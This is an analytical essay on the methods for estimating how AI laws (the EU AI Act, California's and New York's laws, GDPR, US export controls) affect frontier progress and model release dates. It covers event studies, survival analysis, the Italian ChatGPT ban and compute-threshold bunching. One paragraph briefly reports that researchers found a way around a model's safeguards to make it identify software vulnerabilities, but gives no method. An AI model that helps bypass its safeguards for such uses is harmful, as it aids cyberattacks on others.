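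Companies may also prepare for a law that never arrives in the form they expected. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed the current, less strict law a year later, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). Because labs may already have begun preparing for SB 1047, 2024 is a doubtful baseline for measuring the current law's effect. New York changed its law after the governor had signed it. The amendment replaced a definition of large developers based on training compute with one based on revenue, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Developers also had reason to doubt whether state laws would survive. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies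 to challenge those he considered too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

Companies may also respond to a law well after it takes effect. The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* date its enforcement powers, including fines, from August 2026. During the year in between, the Commission expected providers to work informally with the staff of its AI Office. If companies put off expensive changes until they could be fined, comparing the months before and after August 2025 would underestimate the law's effect.

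Trying several dates is a sensible precaution, and researchers at the London School of Economics have tested early policy signals against adoption dates. But a researcher who tries six dates and reports only the one with the largest slowdown will often be reporting a chance result. Researchers should choose the dates in advance, with a reason for each, or report the results for every date they tried.

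### A separate estimate for each quarter

Economists often use an event study, which estimates a separate effect for every quarter around the law's date instead of a single before-and-after difference. According to a lecture at the US National Bureau of Economic Research, 16 papers in the *American Economic Review* in 2022 mentioned event studies or difference-in-differences, and 12 of them tested for differences before the event.

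The regression extends the fixed-effects formula for state laws:

*Y*(*i*,*t*) = *a*(*i*) + *g*(*t*) + Σ *d*(*k*) × *Quarter*(*i*,*t*,*k*) + error

*Quarter* equals 1 if company *i* is in the regulated group and quarter *t* falls *k* quarters after the law's date, and 0 otherwise. Negative values of *k* are quarters before the date. The researcher sets *d*(−1) to zero, which makes the last quarter before the law the base for all the others. In the simplest case, with *R* for the regulated group's average and *U* for the unregulated group's, each coefficient is a small difference-in-differences:

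*d*(*k*) = (*R* at *k* − *R* at −1) − (*U* at *k* − *U* at −1)

If nobody anticipated the law and both groups were on parallel trends, the pre-law coefficients should be close to zero. On a graph, the line should be roughly flat up to the law's date and move away from zero afterward if the law had an effect.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how anticipation changes that picture. Unregulated companies release 20 products every quarter, while regulated companies start cutting back three quarters before the law applies.

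| Quarter | Regulated companies' releases | Coefficient, base −1 | Coefficient, base −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 20 | +3 | 0 |
| −4 | 20 | +3 | 0 |
| −3 | 19 | +2 | −1 |
| −2 | 18 | +1 | −2 |
| −1 | 17 | 0 | −3 |
| 0 | 16 | −1 | −4 |
| +1 | 15 | −2 | −5 |
| +2 | 15 | −2 | −5 |

Measured against the usual base quarter, the law appears to reduce releases by two a quarter. The true reduction is five, because releases had already fallen by three in the base quarter. Positive coefficients in the early quarters are the warning sign of this error. Using an earlier base quarter, from before anyone reacted to the law, gives the right estimate.

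But the same pattern could also mean that the regulated companies were already declining for unrelated reasons, and then it would be wrong to blame the law for five lost releases. Timing helps to distinguish the two explanations. Companies can't anticipate rules that nobody has proposed, so a gap that opened in 2021 can't be a reaction to general-purpose duties that entered the text in December 2022. An early enough baseline is difficult to get for frontier AI, however. Mistral, for example, was founded in 2023, so it has no quarterly data from before lawmakers took up its kind of model.

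Flat pre-law coefficients aren't proof either. The manual for did, a software package for this kind of analysis, warns that the assumptions may hold in earlier periods and fail later, or the reverse. There may also be too little data to reveal a problem, in which case Sun and Shapiro's *Linear Panel Event Studies* advises against emphasising the test. Suppose regulated labs lose half a point a quarter on the Epoch Capabilities Index, for reasons unrelated to the law, and each coefficient has a margin of error of 3 points. Six quarters before the law, the coefficient is +2.5, which is within the margin, so the test doesn't detect the trend. Eight quarters after the law, it is −4.5, which is outside the margin, so the researcher would report a loss of almost four months of progress (at 14 points a year) that the law didn't cause.

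The graph can also mislead. In the older type of regression, a steady decline like this one appears as a straight line through the law's date, so a careful reader can see that nothing changed there. *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods* (Roth, 2024) shows that the default graphs from three popular newer methods may have a kink or a jump at that date even when the older graph is straight. This happens because the software calculates the coefficients before the law differently from those after it. Readers should check which method produced a graph before treating a bend as evidence that the law had an effect.

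An event study, like any difference-in-differences design, can't detect a slowdown that affects every lab equally, so it is more useful for measuring release delays, patents or start-ups than progress at the world frontier.

### From a changed decision to a released model

A law may take years to affect a company's models, even if the company reacts on the first day. Suppose a lab orders a fifth fewer chips for its next data centre because the general-purpose duties began in August 2025. It still has to receive the chips, build the centre, train a model there, test it and release it. The durations below are assumed for illustration, and real stages can overlap.

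| Stage | Short case | Finished | Long case | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and power orders | 3 months | November 2025 | 9 months | May 2026 |
| Construction | 9 months | August 2026 | 18 months | November 2027 |
| Training | 3 months | November 2026 | 6 months | May 2028 |
| Testing | 2 months | January 2027 | 4 months | September 2028 |
| Approval and release | 1 month | February 2027 | 2 months | November 2028 |

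The smaller order first affects a released model 18 months after the decision in the short case and 39 months in the long case. Approval alone can take longer than the table allows; it delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by roughly six months. A study of models released in the year after August 2025 would find no effect from the smaller order, because labs trained all of those models on hardware they had already chosen.

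The lag also depends on which part of the process a duty affects. A rule that adds two months of testing can delay a model that the lab has already trained, so its effect appears almost at once, while the effect of a rule that discourages data-centre investment appears only after every stage from investment to release. If the lab changed its order when negotiators agreed on the text in December 2023, the same durations put the first affected model between June 2025 and March 2027. Part of the effect might then appear before the duties apply.

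A longer window gives slow effects time to appear, but it also gives other causes more time to affect progress. Since the AI Act entered into force, labs have introduced reasoning models, California has started to apply its own law, the US government has temporarily restricted foreign access to leading models, and some labs have voluntarily paused training. A simple comparison of 2024 with 2028 would count the effects of all these events as effects of the Act.

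Even after many years, a law's effect may be smaller than the error in the forecast. Suppose the law begins to affect the frontier after two years and from then on slows it by 1.4 ECI points a year, while forecasters know the speed without the law only to within 2 points a year. After one year, the effect is zero and the forecast may be off by 2 points. After five years, the effect is 4.2 points, but the forecast may be off by 10. The effect never exceeds the possible error, because the error can grow by 2 points a year and the effect grows by only 1.4. Measuring chip orders or construction gives an earlier signal, but of inputs rather than capability.

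### Laws that companies only partly follow

A duty that companies ignore can't slow them down much. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, one of the few duties that outsiders can check. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that researchers had found summaries for 39 models and believed 20 more were missing. By this count, which was preliminary and left out models with a 2027 deadline, about two-thirds of the models that needed a summary had one. Most of the summaries received a C for transparency and a C− to D for usefulness.

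If companies that ignore a law are unaffected by it, then

average effect = share that complies × effect on those that comply

If full compliance delays a company by three months and two-thirds of companies comply, the average delay is two months. That is the effect of the law as companies actually followed it. To estimate the effect under strict enforcement, the researcher has to divide by the share of companies that complied, which gives three months. People debating regulation can easily confuse the two effects, and a study that finds no slowdown under weak enforcement is poor evidence that strict enforcement wouldn't cause one.

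The two-thirds figure shouldn't go straight into this formula, though, because it covers only one paperwork duty. A lab could publish a vague summary while doing expensive safety testing, or the reverse. It's also disputable whether some of the missing summaries were required. OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the AI Accountability Lab concedes that Sol might not need its own if it is built on Luna. Signatures on the EU's voluntary code of practice are no better as a measure, because labs that don't sign are still regulated. Meta refused to sign, according to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*, but it still has the legal duties, and the Commission asks providers that haven't signed to explain how they will comply.

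A law's effect on the frontier depends on which companies comply. If 19 of 20 labs obey a law and fall three months behind, but the lab with the best model ignores it, the frontier doesn't slow. The AI Accountability Lab found only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, with a published summary. If Chinese labs' compliance with the rest of the Act is similarly low, they are closer to an unregulated comparison group than its text suggests, although US export controls still make them a poor one.

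### Laws that follow capability jumps

Capability jumps had prompted regulation well before Mythos. In April 2023, Agence Europe's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation* reported that newly deployed AI systems had led the Parliament's lead negotiators to take up general-purpose AI. Members wanted extra requirements for systems such as ChatGPT. The jump in capability clearly contributed to the stricter version of these rules, but it wasn't the only reason for them. The Council's provisions of December 2022 came within days of ChatGPT's launch, so negotiators must have drafted them before it.

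This usually makes a law look less harmful than it is. Suppose the frontier was gaining 6 points a year, a technical advance raises that to 14, and lawmakers respond with a law that lowers it to 13. Comparing 13 with the old rate of 6 suggests that the law sped up progress by 7 points a year, when it slowed progress by 1. The estimate is 8 points too high because it includes the gain from the advance that prompted the law.

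A researcher who uses a brief period of fast progress as the baseline will instead overestimate the law's effect. If progress would have dropped from 14 points a year to 6 anyway, and the law lowers it to 5, comparing 5 with 14 attributes a slowdown of 9 points a year to the law, when the law caused only 1 point of it. Progress on the ECI has stayed fast so far, so a study of the AI Act is more likely to miss a slowdown than to exaggerate one.

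Controlling for past progress doesn't fully solve this, because lawmakers also act on what they expect. The New York State Senate bill justifies reporting duties partly by the possibility that dangerous capabilities will emerge in future models. If lawmakers' forecasts are even moderately accurate, they will pass laws shortly before progress speeds up, and the data up to that point will look normal.

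*Pre-Event Trends in the Panel Event-Study Design* (Freyaldenhoven, Hansen and Shapiro, 2019) offers a partial remedy for hidden causes that affect both the policy and the outcome. The researcher finds another variable that is related to the policy only through the hidden cause, then uses it to estimate that cause and remove its influence. For AI laws, that variable would have to respond to a capability jump but not to the law. Good candidates are scarce, since investment, hiring and public attention plausibly respond to both. Comparing release dates for the same model in two places avoids much of this difficulty, because the model's capability is the same in both.

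## Release dates in the EU, the UK and the US

Release dates are some of the clearer evidence about regulation, because a jump in capability can't explain why the same model reaches Europe later than the United States. But they measure access to models, not progress at the frontier.

The main study is by GovAI and is also the source of the 71-day wait for Claude 3 Opus's web app. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared availability in the EU and the UK with that in the United States, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or non-release. The report received extensive feedback but no formal peer review.

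### How often Europeans wait

Of the 375 releases, companies delayed or withheld 11% in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26). Together these roughly match the 68 cases whose causes GovAI assessed, so a model affected in both places apparently counts twice. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The remaining three fall in neither group. By that estimate, regulation was the main reason companies delayed or withheld about 7.5% of the 750 possible launches (375 releases in two markets).

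Data protection law, the main regulatory barrier, affected models that handle images, audio or live video more than text models. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the report, made a firmer claim in public than the report does. Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* quotes him as finding that European regulation, "primarily the GDPR", led companies to delay or withhold models. The report's more cautious wording is easier to defend, because its attributions to regulation rest on public statements.

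Earlier complaints about late launches did not compare them with the total number of releases. A commentary in Fortune (2025) blamed European law for the late launches of OpenAI's video generator Sora, Google's Gemini, Meta's AI assistant, Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's AI features. It left out the products that launched on time, which make up about nine in ten releases in GovAI's data.

Meta had the highest rates, with roughly 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU and 15% in the UK. GovAI suggests that delays declined over the years because labs became more commercial, with better compliance departments and more reason to sell everywhere, and because regulators clarified how data protection law applies to language models. A fall in Meta's share of releases could produce a similar decline. For example, if Meta always delays 26% of its releases and the other labs always delay 5%,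 the overall rate falls from 13.4% to 7.1% when Meta's share drops from 40% to 10%, even though no company has changed its behaviour. (The 5% and both shares are invented.) Tracking each company separately would settle whether this explains the decline.

Chance might explain why no public model was delayed in the first five months of 2026, though the mix can't. Over the whole period, the four companies averaged about four releases a month, or about 20 in five months. If the old EU delay rate of 11% still applied, the probability of all 20 arriving on time would be about one in ten. For 60 releases, it would be below one in a thousand. Labs probably release more models now than in 2018, so the improvement is likely to be real, but the average pace alone wouldn't establish it.

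### Too early to judge the AI Act

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. However, the data cover only ten months of duties for general-purpose models, and none of the period in which the European Commission can fine providers. At the average pace, there would be about 40 releases in ten months. If the Act delayed one release in 20, we would expect two delays, with about a one in eight chance of seeing none. Researchers would also have to distinguish any such delays from those caused by data protection law. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that enforcement could create barriers later.

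A repeat of the study should look first at image and audio models. Since August 2, 2026, companies have had to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable format, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Generative systems already on the market by then have until December 2 to comply, but new ones got no extension. Any delays the duty causes should therefore appear among new launches.

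### Who made the decision

Much of the public information about a late launch comes from the company itself. A company that wants looser rules has a reason to blame regulation for a delay that would have happened anyway, and blaming regulation is also less embarrassing than admitting to a shortage of chips.

Apple's September 2026 AI upgrade to Siri is a good example of how hard it is to assign a cause, although it came too late for the GovAI data and Apple isn't one of the four companies. Apple withheld the assistant from iPhones, iPads and watches in the EU, but not in the UK. ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* said the exact reasons were undisclosed, quoted an analyst who thought Apple's closed privacy system conflicted with EU rules, and mentioned the AI Act's new transparency requirements. A Czech report, iDNES.cz's *Chytřejší Siri s AI se v Evropě zatím odkládá*,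 says that Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that makes large platforms open up to rival services. It also includes a reply given to Reuters that the decision not to launch was Apple's alone. Someone coding causes might choose the AI Act from the first article, but competition law or company strategy from the second.

According to iDNES.cz, EU users get the new Siri on Macs. The AI Act and the GDPR apply to Macs too, so neither explains very well why Apple held it back only on mobile devices. The dispute over opening iPhones to other companies' AI systems is a better explanation. If Apple would have launched on iPhones in the EU without the Digital Markets Act, that law caused the delay, even though Apple chose to delay and could have complied and launched on time.

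Similar comparisons could strengthen the attributions in the GovAI data. If a lab launches a model's text features in the EU on time and holds back only its image features, a general server shortage is unlikely to be the reason. A delay that ends days after a regulator issues guidance is better evidence that regulation caused it than a press release is. Two people should also classify each case independently and report how often they agree. Without such checks, the 56 cases are best treated as ones where regulation is a plausible main cause. If a third of those delays would have happened anyway, regulation would account for about 37 of the 68 cases, a little over half.

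### Launches that the comparison misses

The percentages leave out delays that also affect the US and models that labs never announced. If a lab drops a voice assistant at the planning stage because it expects trouble with European regulators, there is no US launch date to compare with, so the delay rate stays the same.

Restricted launches are harder to classify. In early 2026 labs gave GPT-5.5 Cyber, Claude Mythos and GPT Rosalind only to selected organisations. GovAI counted no delayed public models and mentions these three separately. A German bank without Mythos was in the same position as most American banks, but if the selected organisations were mostly American, Europe as a whole still had less access. A study that records only public launches would miss that gap, while one that also records who received each model, and when, would show it.

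### Models that are still waiting

Percentages don't show how long Europeans wait, and an average delay is a poor summary because models that haven't launched in Europe have no delay to include. Leaving them out understates the wait. Counting them as permanently withheld treats a model released in the US last week the same as one released there a year ago.

Medical researchers have this problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and they solve it with survival analysis. In the version for AI releases, a model "survives" for as long as the EU is waiting for it. Let *S*(*t*) be the share of models still waiting *t* days after their American launch. The standard estimate, called Kaplan–Meier after the two statisticians who proposed it, multiplies one factor for every day up to *t* on which a model launches in the EU:

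*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − launches that day ÷ models still waiting that day)

If a model is still unreleased when the data end, researchers count it as waiting for as long as they observed it, then drop it from the calculation. The table shows this for ten invented models.

| Days after US launch | Models waiting | What happens | Share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 launch in the EU | 40% |
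| 30 | 4 | 1 launches in the EU | 30% |
| 50 | 3 | Data end for 1 unreleased model | 30% |
| 70 | 2 | 1 launches in the EU | 15% |
| 200 | 1 | Data end for 1 unreleased model | 15% |

The eight models that reached the EU took 12.5 days on average. The area under the curve also accounts for the other two. Of all the models, 40% are unavailable through the first 30 days, 30% through the next 40, and 15% through the last 130. This gives an average delay of 43.5 days within the first 200, more than three times the average for the eight.

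The method assumes that a model which leaves the data early was as likely to launch in Europe later as those that stayed. This assumption fails if the company had already decided never to launch it there. Older models are also a problem, because companies rarely launch a model once its successor is out. A sensible fix is to measure the wait until Europeans get any model from the same company that is at least as capable, which is also closer to what users care about.

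In the GovAI data, about 89% of releases reached the EU on time, so the curve would drop to 11% on the first day. Only about 41 models would determine the rest of the curve. Researchers could therefore estimate the frequency of EU delays fairly well, but their length much less precisely.

### The UK as a comparison for the EU

The UK has data protection law similar to the EU's. GovAI attributes the EU's higher rate to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of how the law applies to language models. Comparing the two therefore estimates the effect of these differences, while the effect of the shared law largely cancels out. The gap is 4 percentage points, or about 15 releases.

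Since each model can launch in both the UK and the EU, the right test compares its release in one with its release in the other. Models that were on time in both places, or late in both, provide no information about the difference. If every model that was late in the UK was also late in the EU, the remaining 15 were all late only in the EU. If each was equally likely to be late only in the EU or only in the UK, the probability of this result is about one in 33,000. But a lab often makes one decision for a whole family of models, so the delays may not be independent. If three company decisions explain all 15 delays, the probability is one in eight.

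For the length of the wait, researchers could use a Cox regression, which compares how quickly waiting models launch:

EU launch rate on day *t* = UK launch rate on day *t* × *h*

If *h* is 0.5, a model still waiting on a given day is half as likely to launch in the EU that day as in the UK. Fitting a separate launch rate for each company would stop Meta's unusually high number of delays from distorting the result.

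The UK also differs from the EU in ways unrelated to regulation. For example, it shares a language with the United States, and missing language support is one of the non-regulatory causes in the GovAI data. Adding Switzerland to the comparison would help because it shares languages with EU countries but is outside the EU, although companies may treat it as part of one European launch.

The same comparison could in principle isolate the effect of the AI Act, because the Act applies in the EU and not in the UK. The available figures show an EU–UK gap of zero in early 2026 and 4 points over the whole period, so difference-in-differences gives an estimate of −4 points. This would suggest that the Act made releases more punctual, but a likelier explanation is that EU regulators were catching up with the UK in clarifying data protection law during the same years. A study would need to control for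 that, perhaps by looking only at models for which data protection had never been an obstacle.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Companies choose when to launch, so models released late may differ from those released on time in ways that researchers can't observe. Italy's ban on ChatGPT is a natural experiment that avoids part of this problem, because it cut off a whole country at once. Italy imposed the ban on March 31, 2023, over data privacy concerns, and OpenAI disabled ChatGPT for users there. Access returned on April 28, after OpenAI had addressed the concerns.

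Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, used Italy's ban on ChatGPT to measure the tool's effect on programmers. They collected 16 weeks of activity on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, for 88,022 users who gave their location as Italy, France or Portugal. The comparison group was France and Portugal, which are also in the EU, follow the same data protection law and kept ChatGPT. The researchers matched Italian developers with similar developers in France and Portugal, then used difference-in-differences to compare their activity before, during and after the ban.

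| Activity | During the ban | In the four weeks after it |
|---|---|---|
| New projects, code changes and proposed changes | −6.4% | No significant change |
| Reviews, issue reports and discussions | No significant change | +9.6% |
| Use of new programming languages | −8.4% (weak evidence) | No significant change |

Both columns compare Italy with its own level before the ban, after subtracting the change in the other two countries. The 95% confidence interval for the 6.4% runs from about 2% to about 10%. Novices' output fell by 15.2%, while more experienced developers showed no significant change. Bonabi and colleagues also conclude that access to ChatGPT raises knowledge sharing by 9.6%. This is harder to believe, because knowledge sharing didn't fall when developers lost access. They suggest that developers had spare capacity once the tool came back, but chance is at least as good an explanation.

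The 6.4% estimate may also be too high, because Italian output was already falling relative to the other two countries before the ban. None of the weekly differences in that period was statistically significant, so the trends passed the usual test, but relative output was about 6% higher in the first two weeks of the data than in the last week before the ban. Using only the last four weeks before the ban as the baseline, instead of all eight, lowers the estimated loss to about 4%. A steady decline can't explain the whole loss, though, because output returned to roughly its earlier level after the ban.

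The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky studied the same ban and found less harm. Their first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found that developers with an organisational affiliation were about 50% less likely to release software in the first two business days of the ban, then quickly recovered. These developers' total activity didn't change systematically. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found that experienced developers lost only a little output, on routine tasks such as debugging. According to Bonabi and colleagues, Kreitmeir and Raschky also argue that less experienced developers produced more and better work without ChatGPT, the opposite of a 15.2% loss.

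Bonabi and colleagues object that Kreitmeir and Raschky looked only at the four days on either side of the ban's start, and that this is too short a time for software development. That can't fully explain the disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues found their largest weekly loss, 7.9%, in the first week and report that their results hold when they use only that week. The two teams also measured different activities, which may account for some of the disagreement. The average developer seems to have lost between nothing and a tenth of their output.

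*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* found tentative signs that some Italians kept using AI through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Bonabi and colleagues also checked whether developers had switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Output fell by 5.2% in projects whose languages Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in other projects. They treat the two figures as similar, which they are statistically, but some switching would produce a smaller loss in the supported languages. They rule out other chatbots because Google's Bard reached the EU only in July 2023 and Claude only in May 2024, but they leave out Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was already running on GPT-4. Any developers who found a substitute would make the estimated loss smaller than the loss from having no AI at all.

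These figures concern the use of AI and don't measure progress in its capabilities. When Italians lost access to ChatGPT, the product itself didn't change, and OpenAI could go on training its successors in California. Italian programmers could have lost half their output without any effect on frontier capabilities. Multiplying the 6.4% by the 71-day delay for Claude 3 Opus also wouldn't give the effect of that delay, because Italians lost the dominant chatbot when there were few alternatives, while Europeans waiting for Claude's web app in 2024 could use ChatGPT.

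### When the developer's own government cuts access

The US export control directive of June 2026 restricted access to models that an American company had already released. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. The directive arrived on the evening of June 12 and covered foreign nationals both inside the United States and abroad. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it the first known use of export control powers in this way. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

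The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and the response excessive in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had a financial interest in this account because it lost sales, although it did train a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that global access returned on July 1.

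A table of launch dates would not show this. Fable 5's launch date is still June 9, and Americans lost and regained the model at the same time as Europeans, so a comparison with the United States gives a delay of zero. Counting the days a model is available would work better. Fable 5 was available for only about three of its first 22 days. With Mythos 5, American law kept Europeans waiting longer than some Americans. The US government approved the model's return to some US organisations on June 26, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for foreign partners on June 30.

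Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude in the preprint *Sovereign by necessity?* that access to frontier AI is a privilege that the producing country can withdraw within days, even from allies. One 18-day episode shows that this can happen, but not how often it will. Users lost more access than in the longer Claude 3 Opus delay, because the top-ranked model disappeared from the web app and the API together. GovAI suggests that US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

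Unlike the Italian ban, the directive could also have slowed research at the frontier, because it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. If a third of a lab's researchers are foreign nationals and each loses a fifth of their output without the newest model, the lab loses 1.2 days of research over 18 days. If the directive had lasted a year, the loss would have been about 24 days, or 0.9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the current rate, which is still too little to detect in the scores.

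## Training compute and legal thresholds

Training compute is one of the main inputs to a model's capability, and several laws use it to decide which developers have duties. Outsiders can sometimes estimate a model's training compute, which lets researchers measure how close the model came to a precise legal threshold. If developers shrink their training runs to avoid a law, models should cluster just below the threshold.

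The AI Act has two training-compute thresholds. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, training compute above 10²³ operations (FLOP) is one of the signs that a model counts as general-purpose. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, report incidents and take precautions on risk and cybersecurity.

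California's law sets its training-compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Developers above it have the full duties only if they also exceed the law's revenue threshold. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, developers that reach only the compute threshold have a lighter duty to publish information. A US executive order also used 10²⁶, but *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI governance, lists the order as revoked.

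A small developer gains more by staying below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP than by staying below the Californian one, so the European threshold is the better place to look for avoidance. Staying below it doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid being classified as a systemic risk, because the Commission can also consider other technical criteria, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*.

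### Epoch AI's estimates

The largest public source of compute figures is Epoch AI's database, which contained 3,545 models in June 2026. Epoch marks some of them as notable. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model qualifies if it has over 5,000 citations or a million monthly users, if it advanced the state of the art, or if it was historically significant. Expensive models also qualify, with a cutoff of $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Epoch's staff can add other models at their discretion.

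When a developer publishes its training compute, Epoch records that figure. Otherwise it prefers to count the operations. For the usual kind of language model, the formula is

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes over the data

A token is a word or part of a word. If a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, once through, the result is 3.6 × 10²⁵, well above the European line. If the developer keeps those numbers secret but describes its hardware, Epoch uses

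compute = chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, typically 30–50% in large runs. Epoch AI's *Estimation* calculates the training compute of an OpenAI image model that took roughly 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia's V100, which can perform 125 trillion operations a second. With an assumed utilisation of 30%, the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ operations. At 50% it would be 13.5 × 10²¹, so the estimate is somewhat uncertain even for a well-documented training run.

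For the most secretive developers, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models with known compute. When it tested this method on models whose true figures it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

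Benchmark-based estimates are especially unsuitable for studying avoidance. If a lab stays below 10²⁵ FLOP by training more efficiently, its model may score as well as one trained with more compute. A researcher using benchmark scores would then overestimate the model's compute and place it above the threshold. Researchers are therefore more likely to miss avoidance when the lab loses little capability by staying below the threshold.

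Epoch gives each record one of three confidence labels, which correspond to 90% intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. A model with a speculative estimate of 10²⁵ could therefore be just large enough to count as general-purpose in the EU, or large enough to exceed California's threshold.

### Bunching below the line

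Economists developed bunching analysis to study taxpayers who keep their income just under the next tax bracket. To apply it to AI, a researcher counts models in bins of equal width on a logarithmic scale of training compute. The scale is logarithmic because the largest models use thousands of times more compute than the smallest. The researcher then fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins next to the threshold, where the law may have changed developers' choices. The curve shows how many models to expect in those bins without the law.

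In this invented example, the threshold is 10²⁵ and the curve is a straight line fitted to the other five bins.

| Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Models found | Models expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6–2.5 | 10 | 9 |
| 2.5–4.0 | 7 | 8 |
| 4.0–6.3 | 7 | 7 |
| 6.3–10 (just below) | 10 | 6 |
| 10–16 (just above) | 4 | 5 |
| 16–25 | 3 | 4 |
| 25–40 | 4 | 3 |

There are four more models just below the line than expected. Counts like these vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about the square root of the expected number, so the excess is

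(10 − 6) ÷ √6 ≈ 1.6 standard deviations

Chance alone would produce ten or more models about one time in twelve, which is too often to support a conclusion. The expected count is also uncertain, because it comes from a curve fitted to a few noisy bins. If its standard error is 1.5, the excess falls to 1.4 standard deviations.

The bin above the threshold provides a second check. If four developers had shrunk their training runs to get below the threshold, about four models should be missing from that bin. Only one is missing here, so the extra models below the threshold probably have another cause.

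If six models would be expected just below the threshold without the law, a researcher would need to find at least 11 before chance became an unlikely explanation, since chance alone would produce that many about one time in 23. For the study to have an 80% probability of finding at least 11, the true average would have to be about 14. The minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that the study would probably find, is therefore more than a doubling of the number of models just below the threshold. The study would probably miss the effect of a law that made one developer in ten train a smaller model.

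The 10²⁵ threshold is also a round number, and developers may aim for or report round numbers. A placebo test at 10²⁴, where neither the AI Act nor California's law sets a threshold, would show whether they do. Running the test on models from before lawmakers chose the 10²⁵ threshold would also help, although far fewer models were near it then.

Errors in the compute estimates make bunching harder to see and can make it look like an ordinary spread of models. Suppose ten developers all stop at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and each estimate is as accurate as Epoch's "Confident" label implies. If the errors are normally distributed on a log scale, then on average fewer than three of the ten estimates will fall in the bin just below the threshold, and more than four will fall above it.

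### What the public data would allow

No one seems to have published a test for bunching at an AI compute threshold. Epoch's data are free to download, so anyone could attempt one, but few models are usable.

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it can't confidently rule out. It gives a compute estimate for 25 of the 33 and labels nine of those estimates high-precision. None of the nine is for a model from the three leading developers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The list contains no models from 2026, and there appear to be no public compute estimates for closed frontier models from that year.

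Six of the estimates lie between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵, just above the line. Avoidance would produce the opposite pattern, but this is poor evidence against it because Epoch was searching for models above the threshold and examined smaller ones less thoroughly. One of the six, Inflection-2.5, is above the line because of a judgement by Epoch. Its developer said that it had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ by Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch raised this to 1.0 × 10²⁵ because the model outperformed its predecessor, which had used that much. The assumption is reasonable, but it moves one model across the line in a test with six expected models.

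The rules for notable models could also distort the result. Once the most expensive model costs $1 billion, a new one has to cost at least $10 million to qualify as notable on cost. Comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and Epoch AI estimates its compute at 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP might cost around $10 million. Models just below the legal line could then drop out of the notable data while those just above it stay in, which would hide any bunching. A researcher should use the whole database, though Epoch AI warns that models far below the frontier are also less likely to have public documentation.

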